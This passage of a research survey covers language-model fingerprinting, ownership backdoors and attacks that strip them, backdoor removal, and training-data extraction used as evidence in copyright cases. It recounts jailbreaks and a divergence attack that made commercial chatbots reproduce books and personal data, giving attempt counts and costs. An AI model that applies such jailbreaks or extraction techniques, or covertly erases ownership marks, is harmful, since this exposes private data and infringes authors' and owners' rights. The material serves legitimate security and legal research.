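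Further training can damage a fingerprint more seriously, depending on the kind of training. Safety training commonly uses people's preferences between answers. One such method, direct preference optimisation, reduced the success rate of the single-model fingerprint from 78% to 34%, and that of the joint version from 98% to 82%. Another, proximal policy optimisation, barely affected either. Training on a specialised subject did more damage. The joint fingerprint drew the chosen reply from a programming version of Llama 2 only 12% of the time, and from one of the mathematical versions only 4%.

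Those low rates are hard to tell from chance. Models from eight unrelated families gave the chosen reply to 3.5% of the queries on average, and one of them gave it to 8%, so a rate of 4% is not evidence of lineage. The joint search made the fingerprint work on more related models, but it also raised the average for unrelated models from 0.3% to 3.5%. Merging the model with another was less of a problem. The joint fingerprint still succeeded 52% to 94% of the time across eight ways of merging, although some kinds of pruning erased it altogether.

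None of this training targeted the weakness the fingerprints depend on. TRAP, LLMPrint and SRAF all use the same search that attackers use to find jailbreak suffixes. Training a model to resist such suffixes might therefore also disable the fingerprints, but none of the three studies tested this. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is less likely to disable them, because a request for a random word is harmless.

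Resistance to ordinary injected instructions, which threatens ICML's test, may not matter much here either. When Hu and colleagues replaced the optimised suffixes with hand-written injections, the method recognised only 1.1% of the further-trained Llama variants. The fingerprint therefore depends on how a particular model responds to optimised text, and hardly at all on its general tendency to follow instructions.

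### A fingerprint in the refusals

Safety training can also supply a fingerprint. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, give a model thousands of harmful and harmless requests and record its internal activations. At each layer, they subtract the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Averaging these differences over the middle layers gives a single direction, the refusal vector. They compare two models by calculating the cosine similarity of their refusal vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

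Similarity to the original model was 0.97 to 0.99 for quantised copies, 0.68 to 0.93 for fully fine-tuned models and 0.67 to 0.79 for merged ones. Independently trained models scored within about 0.03 of zero. The method assigned all 76 derivatives in the main test to the correct family out of six. A high score shows common ancestry but not which model, if either, was derived from the other, since two separate descendants of Llama 3.1 scored 0.95 with each other.

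Removing a model's refusals weakens this fingerprint without erasing it. Two models that other developers had altered in this way still scored 0.47 and 0.50. Xu and Sheng suggest that such a drop could reveal tampering with safety training. But a distilled model, meaning one trained on another model's outputs, scored between 0.53 and 0.63 with most of its relatives, so a score near 0.5 could also result from distillation. A pruned model scored only about 0.3 with its relatives. Xu and Sheng did not test retraining designed to rotate or erase the vector.

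It is also unclear how much of the fingerprint comes from safety training. Independently trained models organise their activations differently, so almost any internal direction would look unrelated between them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models in this comparison, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, close to the values Xu and Sheng found. Two other white-box methods that ignore refusals also identified every model in a test on 48 derivatives. Refusals may mainly be a convenient way to measure structure that a model inherits with its weights.

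The method needs white-box access to the suspect model. It could help a regulator or model marketplace that can demand the weights, but not an owner who can only query a rival's service.

### Jailbroken models that name another company

Distillation lets a developer imitate a model without having its weights. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of distillation by using jailbreaks to make models contradict their stated identity. An automated tool repeatedly rewrote the scenarios framing questions about a model's developer, location and technology, and kept the versions that produced contradictions. A second model compared the answers with known facts.

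The researchers calculated three scores. The loose score counts any contradiction, and the strict score counts only claims to be another known model or to come from another known company. The hard score also requires an identity-related keyword in the answer and none in the prompt, so that the prompt could not have suggested it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 34%, 25% and 7%. The drop to 7% suggests that the prompts' wording may have encouraged many of the contradictions.

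GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 contradicted themselves most, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao-Pro hardly ever did. About a third of Qwen-Max's false claims under the strict score involved Claude. In some of them it first declined to play a role and then said it was Claude, in words very close to Claude's own. Matching wording is better evidence of imitation than the name alone, because a model is less likely to learn the wording than the name from articles about Claude.

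A name alone is weak evidence because a model can learn it without deliberate imitation. Many web pages contain conversations in which a chatbot says who made it, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model can absorb these statements during pre-training. Jailbroken models also make things up, including nonexistent products such as "PersonGPT". A confused model is likely to name a famous company whether or not its developer used that company's outputs.

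The test can also miss real imitation. Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, but Phi-4 did not have the highest score. Most of its responses named Microsoft as its developer, alone or with OpenAI. They infer that Microsoft had carefully curated what the model learned about its identity.

Post-training can remove the contradictions while leaving the imitation in place. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B had a strict score of 20.8%, against 0.1% for the instruction-trained version. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 28.8% and 8.2%. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more heavily distilled, but the instruction-trained version starts from the base model's weights and so inherits whatever the base model learned from other models. A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that the extra training taught the models to identify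 themselves by the right name.

This signal can fade quickly as developers release new versions. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) asked 16 models disguised identity questions, with up to three follow-up questions per conversation. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82% across models. Between successive versions, it fell from 61% to 11% for Moonshot AI's Kimi and from 74% to 14% for Alibaba's Qwen Plus. The developers may have stopped training on other models' outputs or taught the new versions to identify themselves correctly. Krishna and Jain consider stronger identity training a possible reason, and they describe their results as correlative, not concrete evidence of distillation.

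## Backdoors planted by owners to prove a model is theirs

The fingerprints in the previous section came from quirks a model already had on release. Xiong, Wu and colleagues point out in *iSeal* (2026) that anyone with access to a model can extract such quirks and claim to own the model. An owner can get stronger evidence by training a secret behaviour into the model before releasing it.

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, proposed using a backdoor to prove who owns a model. Neural networks usually have far more parameters than their task needs, so an attacker can train one to give wrong answers to a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest. Adi and colleagues planted such wrong answers on the owner's behalf.

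The owner of an image classifier collects 100 abstract images, gives each a secret, random label such as "automobile", and trains the classifier on them together with the ordinary images. To test a suspect classifier, the owner submits the 100 images and counts how many receive their secret labels. In experiments with ten possible labels, classifiers marked this way gave the secret label to all 100 images, while an unmarked classifier did so for 7. With 100 possible labels, the unmarked classifier gave the secret label to only one image. The marking changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than half a percentage point.

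Adi and colleagues also tested what happens when a thief adds a second mark to a stolen classifier to claim it. After further training, the original mark remained but the second had largely faded. Marks planted from the start of training generally lasted better than those added to a finished model. Marks also partly survived when the researchers retrained a classifier for a different set of images, but to find them the researchers had to put the original output layer back, which an owner with only black-box access cannot do.

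### Tying each answer to its question

For a language model, the owner makes the backdoor from text instead of images. The owner writes secret questions, chooses a reply to each and trains the model to give those replies, mixing in ordinary conversations to help keep its other behaviour unchanged. To test a suspect service later, the owner asks it the secret questions and counts the expected replies.

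The accused company can object that the owner made up the prompt-reply pairs afterwards. Every model gives some strange answers, and a dishonest claimant could collect a few and present them as a fingerprint. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) describes a method that does not let the owner choose the replies. The Microsoft researchers presented it at ICLR in 2026.

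Their method uses a cryptographic hash function, SHA-256, which turns any text into a number that looks random. The same text always gives the same number, but changing a single letter gives an unrelated one, and the only practical way to get a particular result is trial and error. The owner first writes a list of questions, *Q*, and a list of 256 short replies, *R*, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question *q*, the owner joins *q*, the whole of *Q* and the whole of *R* into one text and computes

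reply number = Hash(*q*, *Q*, *R*) mod 256

where "mod 256" means the remainder after dividing by 256. If the remainder is 17, the model must learn to answer that question with reply number 17.

Anyone who has the two lists can repeat the calculation and confirm that the owner did not choose the replies. Because the whole list of questions goes into every hash, rewording one question changes the expected replies to all of them. So a claimant who notices that a model answers some question oddly cannot simply add that question to the list and declare the odd answer the expected one.

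Russinovich and colleagues use ten questions and accept two matches as proof. Let *p* be the probability that an unrelated model gives any one expected reply by chance. If the matches are independent, the probability of at least *m* matches in *k* questions is the sum, for *i* from *m* to *k*, of

C(*k*, *i*) × *p*<sup>*i*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*−*i*</sup>

where C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* questions out of *k*. Before fingerprinting, the four models in the study gave the expected replies an average probability of less than 0.0005, so the researchers cautiously set *p* at 0.001. The probability of no matches in ten is then 0.99004 and that of exactly one is 0.00991. This leaves about 0.000045, or 1 in 22,000, for two or more. Requiring three matches would reduce it to about 1 in 8 million. A copy that still gives each reply 90% of the time would pass the two-match test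 more than 99.99% of the time.

These odds apply to a single list of questions fixed in advance. A dishonest claimant could prepare many lists, and about one in 22,000 would pass by luck. Hashing makes this more work but does not prevent it when two matches are enough. It would help to require, as Adi and colleagues' scheme does, that the owner publish a commitment before any test, for example on a time-stamped public ledger. A commitment is a sealed digital record of the secret inputs and labels. Nobody can read it until the owner opens it, and the owner cannot change it. If the owner publishes it before releasing the model, the claim cannot be based on answers the model gave later.

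Two parties can also both have genuine fingerprints in the same model. Suppose one company publishes a model, a second trains it further and adds its own fingerprint, and a third copies the result. Russinovich and colleagues settle the dispute by establishing which fingerprint came first. The first company proves that its fingerprint did by showing that it is also in the second company's model.

System prompts can disrupt this test too, since a model told to talk like a pirate may not begin its answer with "Sure". The researchers therefore trained the fingerprint under many different system prompts, to teach the model to ignore them when it is asked a secret question. Under seven disruptive prompts, the model still gave the expected reply to questions made of random tokens with a probability above 99%, and to natural questions with an average probability of 82.8%.

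Having another model rewrite every output did more damage, leaving only two of the ten replies recognisable. Russinovich and colleagues count this as a success because their threshold is two matches, but one fewer would have failed. If each reply had a 20% chance of staying recognisable, the owner would find two or more matches only about 62% of the time. However, rewriting every output is expensive, and a thief with a model good enough to do it might not need the stolen one.

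### Each proof gives away evidence

To convince a court, an owner must show at least one secret question and its reply. The accused host then knows them too, and can block the question or train the model to answer it differently. Xiong and colleagues add that the host may share them with other people who have copies of the model. Adi and colleagues had noticed this problem in 2018. They suggested planting several backdoors and revealing a different one each time, but planting too many reduces the model's accuracy.

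Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) tried to raise that limit in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. They assume the worst case, in which a fingerprint becomes public and useless after one test. They report that earlier methods had planted at most 100 question-and-reply pairs in a language model. Pairing natural questions with random replies made the model noticeably worse beyond 256 pairs. Questions made of random words did less harm, but a host can easily filter them out.

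Their solution is to choose replies that are unusual but still sensible. For each question, the original model ranks the possible next tokens by probability. The owner sets aside the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. If the question is what to drink at breakfast, and "coffee", "tea" and "juice" make up the first 80%, the owner might pick "cocoa". Teaching a model to answer "cocoa" changes it much less than teaching it an unrelated answer such as "parliament".

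With this method, the researchers planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B without significantly reducing its performance. When they planted 1,024 and then trained the model further on a standard set of instructions, 77% of the fingerprints survived, compared with 8.9% of fingerprints with random replies. When they planted 8,192, more than 60% survived.

The disadvantage is that a sensible reply proves less, because another model might give it too. If the owner picks each reply at random from *w* candidates, an unrelated model has at most a 1 in *w* chance of matching it. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues show that the probability of at least *m* matches in *M* questions is then no more than

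exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/*w*)²)

provided that *m* is larger than *M*/*w*. With three candidates, 16 matches out of 16 would happen by chance less than once in a million tests. If further training had erased some of the fingerprints, the owner could reach the same level of confidence with 60 matches out of 100. At 100 questions per test, 24,576 fingerprints would last for about 245 tests. This bound is pessimistic, since the original model gave the chosen replies an average probability of only 1.4%, so an owner could probably manage with fewer questions.

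A large supply of fingerprints also helps an owner who gives each customer a differently marked copy to learn which customer leaked the model. Customers who pool their copies could refuse to answer any question on which the copies disagree. To counter this, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues plant each fingerprint in a random selection of the copies, so that any small group of customers will share some fingerprints that they cannot find by comparing copies. In a test with 2,048 copies and three colluding customers, they almost always identified at least one of the three when they used more than 2,048 fingerprints in total, or about 500 per copy.

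Adding more fingerprints does not help if the same conditions make them all fail. Russinovich and colleagues tested the scalable method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct under their own disruptive system prompts, and its success rate fell from 100% to below 10%. A different training setting raised the rate to about 90% but made the model less reliable at following ordinary system prompts.

Xiong and colleagues try to make each disclosure less useful to the thief. A registration authority creates a secret key for an encoder, a separate program that scrambles text and never becomes part of the model. The owner trains the model to recover the original text from the scrambled version. In a dispute, a judge sends scrambled texts to the suspect service and checks whether the replies are similar enough to the originals. A thief who sees a few of these pairs learns neither the key nor the other pairs. Xiong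 and colleagues report that the test succeeded on all 12 models tested, against more than ten attacks. However, both sides must trust the authority and the judge, and a host that filters its inputs may find scrambled text suspicious.

### Hosts that expect the test

Fingerprinting can work well against someone who does not expect it. In 2024 the developers of Llama3-V withdrew it after outsiders used black-box fingerprinting to show that it derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, another team's model that the developers had not credited. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, cite this case but argue that researchers had mostly tested fingerprints against accidental damage, such as ordinary further training. They studied a host that tries to avoid detection but must keep the model useful to paying customers. The host has the model's weights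 and knows which fingerprinting method the owner used, but does not know the secret questions.

The researchers attacked ten schemes, eight that plant something in the model and two that search for existing quirks. In eight of the ten, including Chain & Hash and the scalable method, the attacks stopped every fingerprint query from giving the owner a match. They stopped 94% of queries in another scheme and 65% in the last. The paper's abstract describes all ten as completely bypassed, which overstates the result for those two. Most of the attacks lowered the model's average score on four standard benchmarks by less than 10%, and some did not lower it at all.

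An owner may still be able to support a claim of ownership when most of the queries fail. The attack blocked 100% of Chain & Hash queries when the reply had to begin with the expected words, but about 95% when the words could appear anywhere in the reply. With 128 planted fingerprints, about six would still have matched. An unrelated model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each query would produce 0.13 matches on average, so six would be strong evidence. But the more lenient rule makes accidental matches more likely. One of the expected replies was the word "Every", which could easily appear in an ordinary answer. An owner would have to measure the false-positive rate again under the new rule before relying on those six matches.

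The scheme that held up best relies on a statistical pattern rather than a memorised reply. The owner trains the model to slightly favour certain words when it answers questions on a particular subject, such as health care, and then checks for that pattern. Nasery, Contente and colleagues note that an owner could combine evidence from many answers, so losing 65% of the queries need not prevent detection. A later version of that work, *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), reports that the fingerprint survived every scenario its developers tested, including paraphrased outputs and further training on conversations in French.

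Nasery, Contente and colleagues recommend that secret questions look like ordinary ones, that the model not be unusually confident in the expected replies, and that owners not require an exact match. They also advise making fingerprints independent, so that finding one does not help a host find others. These recommendations conflict to some extent with the owner's need for proof, because a less conspicuous fingerprint, such as a sensible reply, is easier to match by chance.

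### Removing backdoors for safety

A company that hosts a model can erase the owner's fingerprint with no dishonest intent. If it downloaded the model, it has good reason to worry about sabotage, such as a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code. The fingerprint has the same structure as a malicious backdoor and differs only in who planted it and why, and the weights don't record either. A method that removes backdoors without knowing their triggers therefore has no obvious way to spare the fingerprint.

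Adi and colleagues prove that a thief cannot easily remove the mark. They assume that removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger takes about as much work as training a new model. Safety researchers are trying to make that assumption false by finding easier ways to remove backdoors. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, in which backdoors survived further training as long as the trigger remained unknown. Such persistence helps owners protect their fingerprints but makes it harder for companies to remove backdoors planted by saboteurs.

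Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *MEraser* that training on fewer than 1,000 examples removed backdoor-based fingerprints from several kinds of language model while maintaining performance. They designed their method to attack fingerprints, so their result does not show how often a general safety procedure would erase one by accident.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) plants eight backdoors in a model, removes one at a time and measures the effect on the other seven. Two of the eight make the model print a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", after three random words. An owner could use either as a fingerprint as is. The research aims to find a way to remove backdoors whose triggers nobody knows. If removing known backdoors also weakens unknown ones, a company could erase the owner's fingerprint by planting a few backdoors of its own and training them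 away.

Tools that scan models for backdoors may also detect fingerprints. Russinovich and colleagues argue that conventional detection methods are ineffective against their fingerprint because it is a benign backdoor. This may be true of a detector that looks for harmful outputs, but one that looks for unusual memorisation would probably treat a harmless reply the same way as a harmful one. They also point out that the fixed reply in an earlier fingerprinting scheme appeared three times in 10,000 outputs generated without the secret question. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for models with published weights. If such scanners become common, a company that publishes a fingerprinted model may have to explain why it contains a backdoor. The explanation would be easier to believe if the company had published a commitment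 beforehand, but proving what the backdoor does would mean revealing it.

Some researchers think a saboteur's backdoor can be removed while the owner's is kept. *BackFlush* (2026) makes this a formal requirement for cleaning a model. After cleaning, the saboteur's trigger must no longer work, ordinary inputs must still get ordinary answers, and a check with the owner's key must give the same result as before. Only someone with the key can confirm the last condition, so a company that downloaded the model could not do so unless the owner shared the key. A registration authority like the one Xiong and colleagues propose could run the check for both sides.

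Backdoors can also be removed one at a time. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) finds that a backdoor can correspond to a single direction in a model's internal activations. Its method edits the weights to remove that direction while preserving the model's refusals, and it outperformed the alternatives against six attacks on two families of models. The paper recommends targeted editing over broad retraining when information about the trigger is available. A targeted edit seems more likely than broad retraining to leave an unrelated fingerprint intact, although the study concerns malicious backdoors. If an owner revealed a fingerprint's trigger in court, the same kind of edit would help a thief remove that fingerprint.

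Theory does not rule out both protecting a model from backdoors and proving who owns it. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) studies a related conflict between backdoor-based ownership marks and defences against adversarial inputs, which are inputs crafted to make a model err. It proves that every learning task allows at least one of three things: an ownership mark, a defence, or an attack that fools every efficient defender. It also identifies a class of relatively simple tasks that always allow a defence, some of which also allow a mark that is secure against fast attackers. Because the theorem concerns adversarial inputs, it does not settle whether a company can remove an unknown backdoor from a language model and leave the owner's in place.

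Until someone can do that reliably, an owner who finds no fingerprint in a copy cannot tell whether a thief removed it or a licensed customer cleaned the model as a precaution.

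## Recovering training text as evidence in copyright and privacy disputes

Unlike a model's owner, novelists who suspect that a company trained a model on their books cannot plant a fingerprint in it before its release, but the model may have memorised parts of the books. A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights encode that piece closely enough for someone to recover it. If an extraction attack makes the model reproduce a long passage from a novel, the novelist has evidence that the passage was in the training data. People whose private details appear in a model's output may have similar evidence.

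### Why a long match is strong evidence

The probability that a model produces a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the text before it, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gave each correct token in a 50-token passage (about 38 words) a probability of 50%, it would produce the passage about once in a quadrillion attempts. Even at 90% per token, it would succeed about once in 200. A model hardly ever sustains such high probabilities over 50 tokens unless it has memorised the passage.

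Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They looked for chance overlaps between a large training dataset and news articles written after it was created, which the models could not have seen. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlaps longer than 25 tokens. To be safe, they counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, twice that length.

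Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested Meta's Llama models on four books published after the models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, they found nothing they would count as memorised. In one novel, the likeliest of about 62,000 passages had a roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated.

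When a model reproduces a passage from a book, this shows that the passage was in its training data, but the model may have learned it from another source. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still reproduce a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These passages were famous quotations that appear in the book, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. To show that a company used the book itself, a claimant needs passages that rarely appear elsewhere.

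### How often a passage appears

A model that has memorised a passage may still produce it only occasionally, because the software picks each token partly at random. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore measures how likely a passage is to appear over repeated attempts. Let *q* be the probability that the model produces the passage in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the probability that the passage appears at least once is

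1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a model produces a passage with probability *q* = 0.001 per attempt, the probability that the passage never appears in *n* = 1,000 attempts is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%. A tester who finds nothing in 1,000 attempts therefore has not ruled out that the model produces the passage at that rate.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) rearranges the formula to give the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen probability *p*:

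*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

The tester would need almost 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the same passage. Someone with the model's weights can calculate *q* without generating any text, by running the known passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

The value of *q* also depends on the prompt and on how the software picks tokens. Cooper and colleagues point out that when a passage has a *q* of about 0.001 under ordinary random sampling, a single search for the most probable continuation can often recover it almost word for word.

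### The 2023 extraction from ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities tried to recover training text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. Existing attacks suggested it had memorised almost nothing. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced were part of a 50-token match with known web text, compared with about 0.85% for a similar OpenAI model that continued text instead of chatting.

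The researchers then found an unusual kind of input that made the model stop responding like a chatbot and continue text as a pre-trained model would. With this input, it produced memorised text about 150 times as often as before. For $200 in query fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers combined four public datasets into a 9-terabyte collection and searched it for exact matches to the model's output. They probably undercounted the memorized text, because they could not confirm any that was missing from the collection.

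The researchers checked 15,000 outputs and found that 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Of the outputs that appeared to contain such information, 85.8% matched the collection. The model may have made up the details in the rest or learned them from pages outside the collection. A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so it needs an independent check even more than a long passage does.

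The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and published it 90 days later. OpenAI began filtering the inputs, and 404 Media reported that ChatGPT was flagging such requests as violations of its terms of service. In January 2024, the Dropbox engineers Breitenbach and Wood found that the filter missed some variations. They recovered memorised text from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (*Bye Bye Bye*, 2024). OpenAI confirmed the problem and widened the filter within days of their report.

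Nasr and colleagues had expected something like this. Their blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, distinguishes an exploit, which is a way of attacking a system, from the underlying vulnerability. Blocking certain inputs stopped the exploit, but the model had still memorised its training data, and other inputs could disrupt its chat behaviour.

### Whole books from open and commercial models

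Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, to measure how much of 200 books the models had memorised. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file sharing. The researchers divided each book into overlapping 100-token windows and calculated the probability that a model, given the first half of a window, would produce the second half exactly. They counted a window as extractable if this probability was at least 0.001. They didn't need a jailbreak, because these models simply continue text.

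For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the extractable passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time covered 43%. The model had also memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it generated the entire book with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect copy.

These books were exceptional. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, and for most of the 200 books the extractable passages covered less than 2% of the text. Meta had trained the Llama models on Books3, so the test revealed little about most of the books Meta had used. Richard Kadrey was one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data, but less than 0.4% of his book *Sandman Slim* was extractable from any of the models.

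How much the test found also depended on the length of the prompts. The extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues moved from open-weight models to commercial ones. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books from four models, using only black-box access. Eleven of the books were still in copyright in the United States. They first tested whether a model would continue a short piece of a book, using a jailbreak if it refused, and then tried to extract the rest. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

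| Model | Jailbreak needed | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | No | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures do not show which model memorised the most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The 4% from GPT-4.1 still came to about 3,200 words. Once a model had begun to continue *Harry Potter*, obtaining the rest cost about $120 for Claude and $2.44 for Gemini, so an individual author could afford such a test.

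As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had been trained. As expected, none of the models could continue it. They also failed to continue *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel included in Books3. A tester with black-box access therefore cannot distinguish a book that a model was never trained on from one that it was trained on but did not memorise.

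### The New York Times and the accusation of hacking

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and attached examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI blamed such copying on a "rare bug", according to *OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'* (Metz, 2024).

In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the New York Times's lawsuit. In its motion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), OpenAI accused the newspaper of having "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It argued that the Times had made tens of thousands of attempts and exploited a bug that OpenAI had promised to address. It also complained that the newspaper had uploaded material from specific articles, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results* (2024).

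The Times replied that it had needed to prompt ChatGPT with only the first few words or sentences of its articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reports that the newspaper also objected that OpenAI was treating the detection of copying as the wrongdoing.

Even if the Times did make tens of thousands of attempts, chance would not explain long matches. A passage with a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, like the likeliest one in Cooper and colleagues' control novel, would have about one chance in 200 billion of appearing in 50,000 attempts. Uploading part of an article does not explain the matches either, unless the model merely repeated that part.

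The number of attempts matters more for deciding who is responsible for the copy. Cooper and colleagues consider the case against a developer stronger when simple prompts produce copied text. If a plaintiff's lawyer has to run hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one copy, they think the lawyer should probably bear some of the responsibility. Using a jailbreak can also weaken the claim that the developer distributes copies to ordinary users, but the model could not have reproduced the book unless it had memorised it.

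The case was still undecided in November 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers involved were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could settle issues without a trial. Two orders had already narrowed the claims. The main dispute is now whether training is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The US government supports OpenAI's position that it is. In October the news organisations asked the judge not to rule that training is fair use, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

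The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was probably fair use, but that reproducing web pages fetched to answer a question probably was not. A chatbot can copy a fetched page without having memorised it, so anyone testing for memorisation should first turn off web search.

### Rulings in Germany and California

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, won a case against OpenAI in Munich in November 2025. As Ahmed and colleagues explain, the court found that both the extracted text and the memorised version in the model's weights can be infringing copies. Simple prompts were enough to extract the text, which made it harder for OpenAI to blame an attack. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in January 2026.

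The Munich court reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court heard research on extracting training data and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a work imperfectly but still contains it. The court held that memorisation in the model is itself a form of copying, which contradicts a UK court's ruling in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must also pay damages.

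Claimants in California had less success with this kind of evidence. In June 2025, two judges ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training a language model can be fair use, within limits. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in both cases lacked compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. About two months later, the same researchers began extracting entire books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But those were not the plaintiffs' books, and memorisation varies too much between books for one author to rely on another's result. Of the authors suing Meta, for example, Coates could have shown that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but Kadrey would have found almost nothing of *Sandman Slim* in the same model.

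Cooper and colleagues argue that this variation makes class actions a poor fit for claims about memorisation, because class members must share the same basic facts. The variation also makes averages misleading, because a developer can correctly say that its model memorises very little of its training data even if the model contains nearly all of one author's novel.

### A filter can hide the evidence

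Output filters and refusals can stop a chatbot from reproducing a publisher's articles or people's phone numbers. However, they do not remove the text from the weights, and they make it harder for the publisher, or anyone else with only black-box access, to show that the model contains it.

GPT-4.1 had memorised more text than the main test by Ahmed and colleagues revealed. In that test, the model refused to continue *Harry Potter* after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they tested the chapters of each book separately and retried after refusals, so the earlier refusal did not show how much the model had memorised.

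Some filters may reveal information about the text they block. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty response with a link to documentation about preventing the recitation of copyrighted material. The filter was probably reacting to text that the model had begun to produce, so the notice is a clue that the text was in the model's training data. A general refusal is much less informative, since a developer can train a model to decline to quote any novel, including those that were not in its training data.

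The accused company can also stop the test from working. If OpenAI had completely fixed the fault described in its motion, later claimants could not have repeated the Times's test, even with the model's training data unchanged. Claimants can protect themselves by saving dated outputs and recording the exact model version before they complain. They may also need to act before the company withdraws the model. By 29 November 2025, less than three months after Ahmed and colleagues notified Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in the Claude app. Ten days later, their method still worked on some of the systems they tested.

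Developers can also reduce memorisation itself, for example by removing duplicate texts from the training data. This protects rights holders better than a filter, because the model holds less of their work. But a developer may still have trained on a copy of each book without permission, and extraction would be less likely to reveal this.

### What discovery can show instead

During a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over evidence, a process known as discovery. If that evidence includes the training data, the claimant's experts can search it for the book. The search would show whether the company used the book and how many copies the data contained, regardless of what the model memorised. A search of Meta's data would find *Sandman Slim*, for instance, although extraction recovered almost none of the book. Searching a large training set is feasible, since Nasr and colleagues indexed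 their 9-terabyte collection and ran all of their searches in three weeks on one large computer.

With access to the weights, experts can instead measure how much of the book the model retained, because they can calculate *q* for every passage without having to get past a filter or a refusal. This took Cooper and colleagues roughly three hours on one graphics processor for each combination of book and model, or 394 GPU-days for more than 3,000 experiments.

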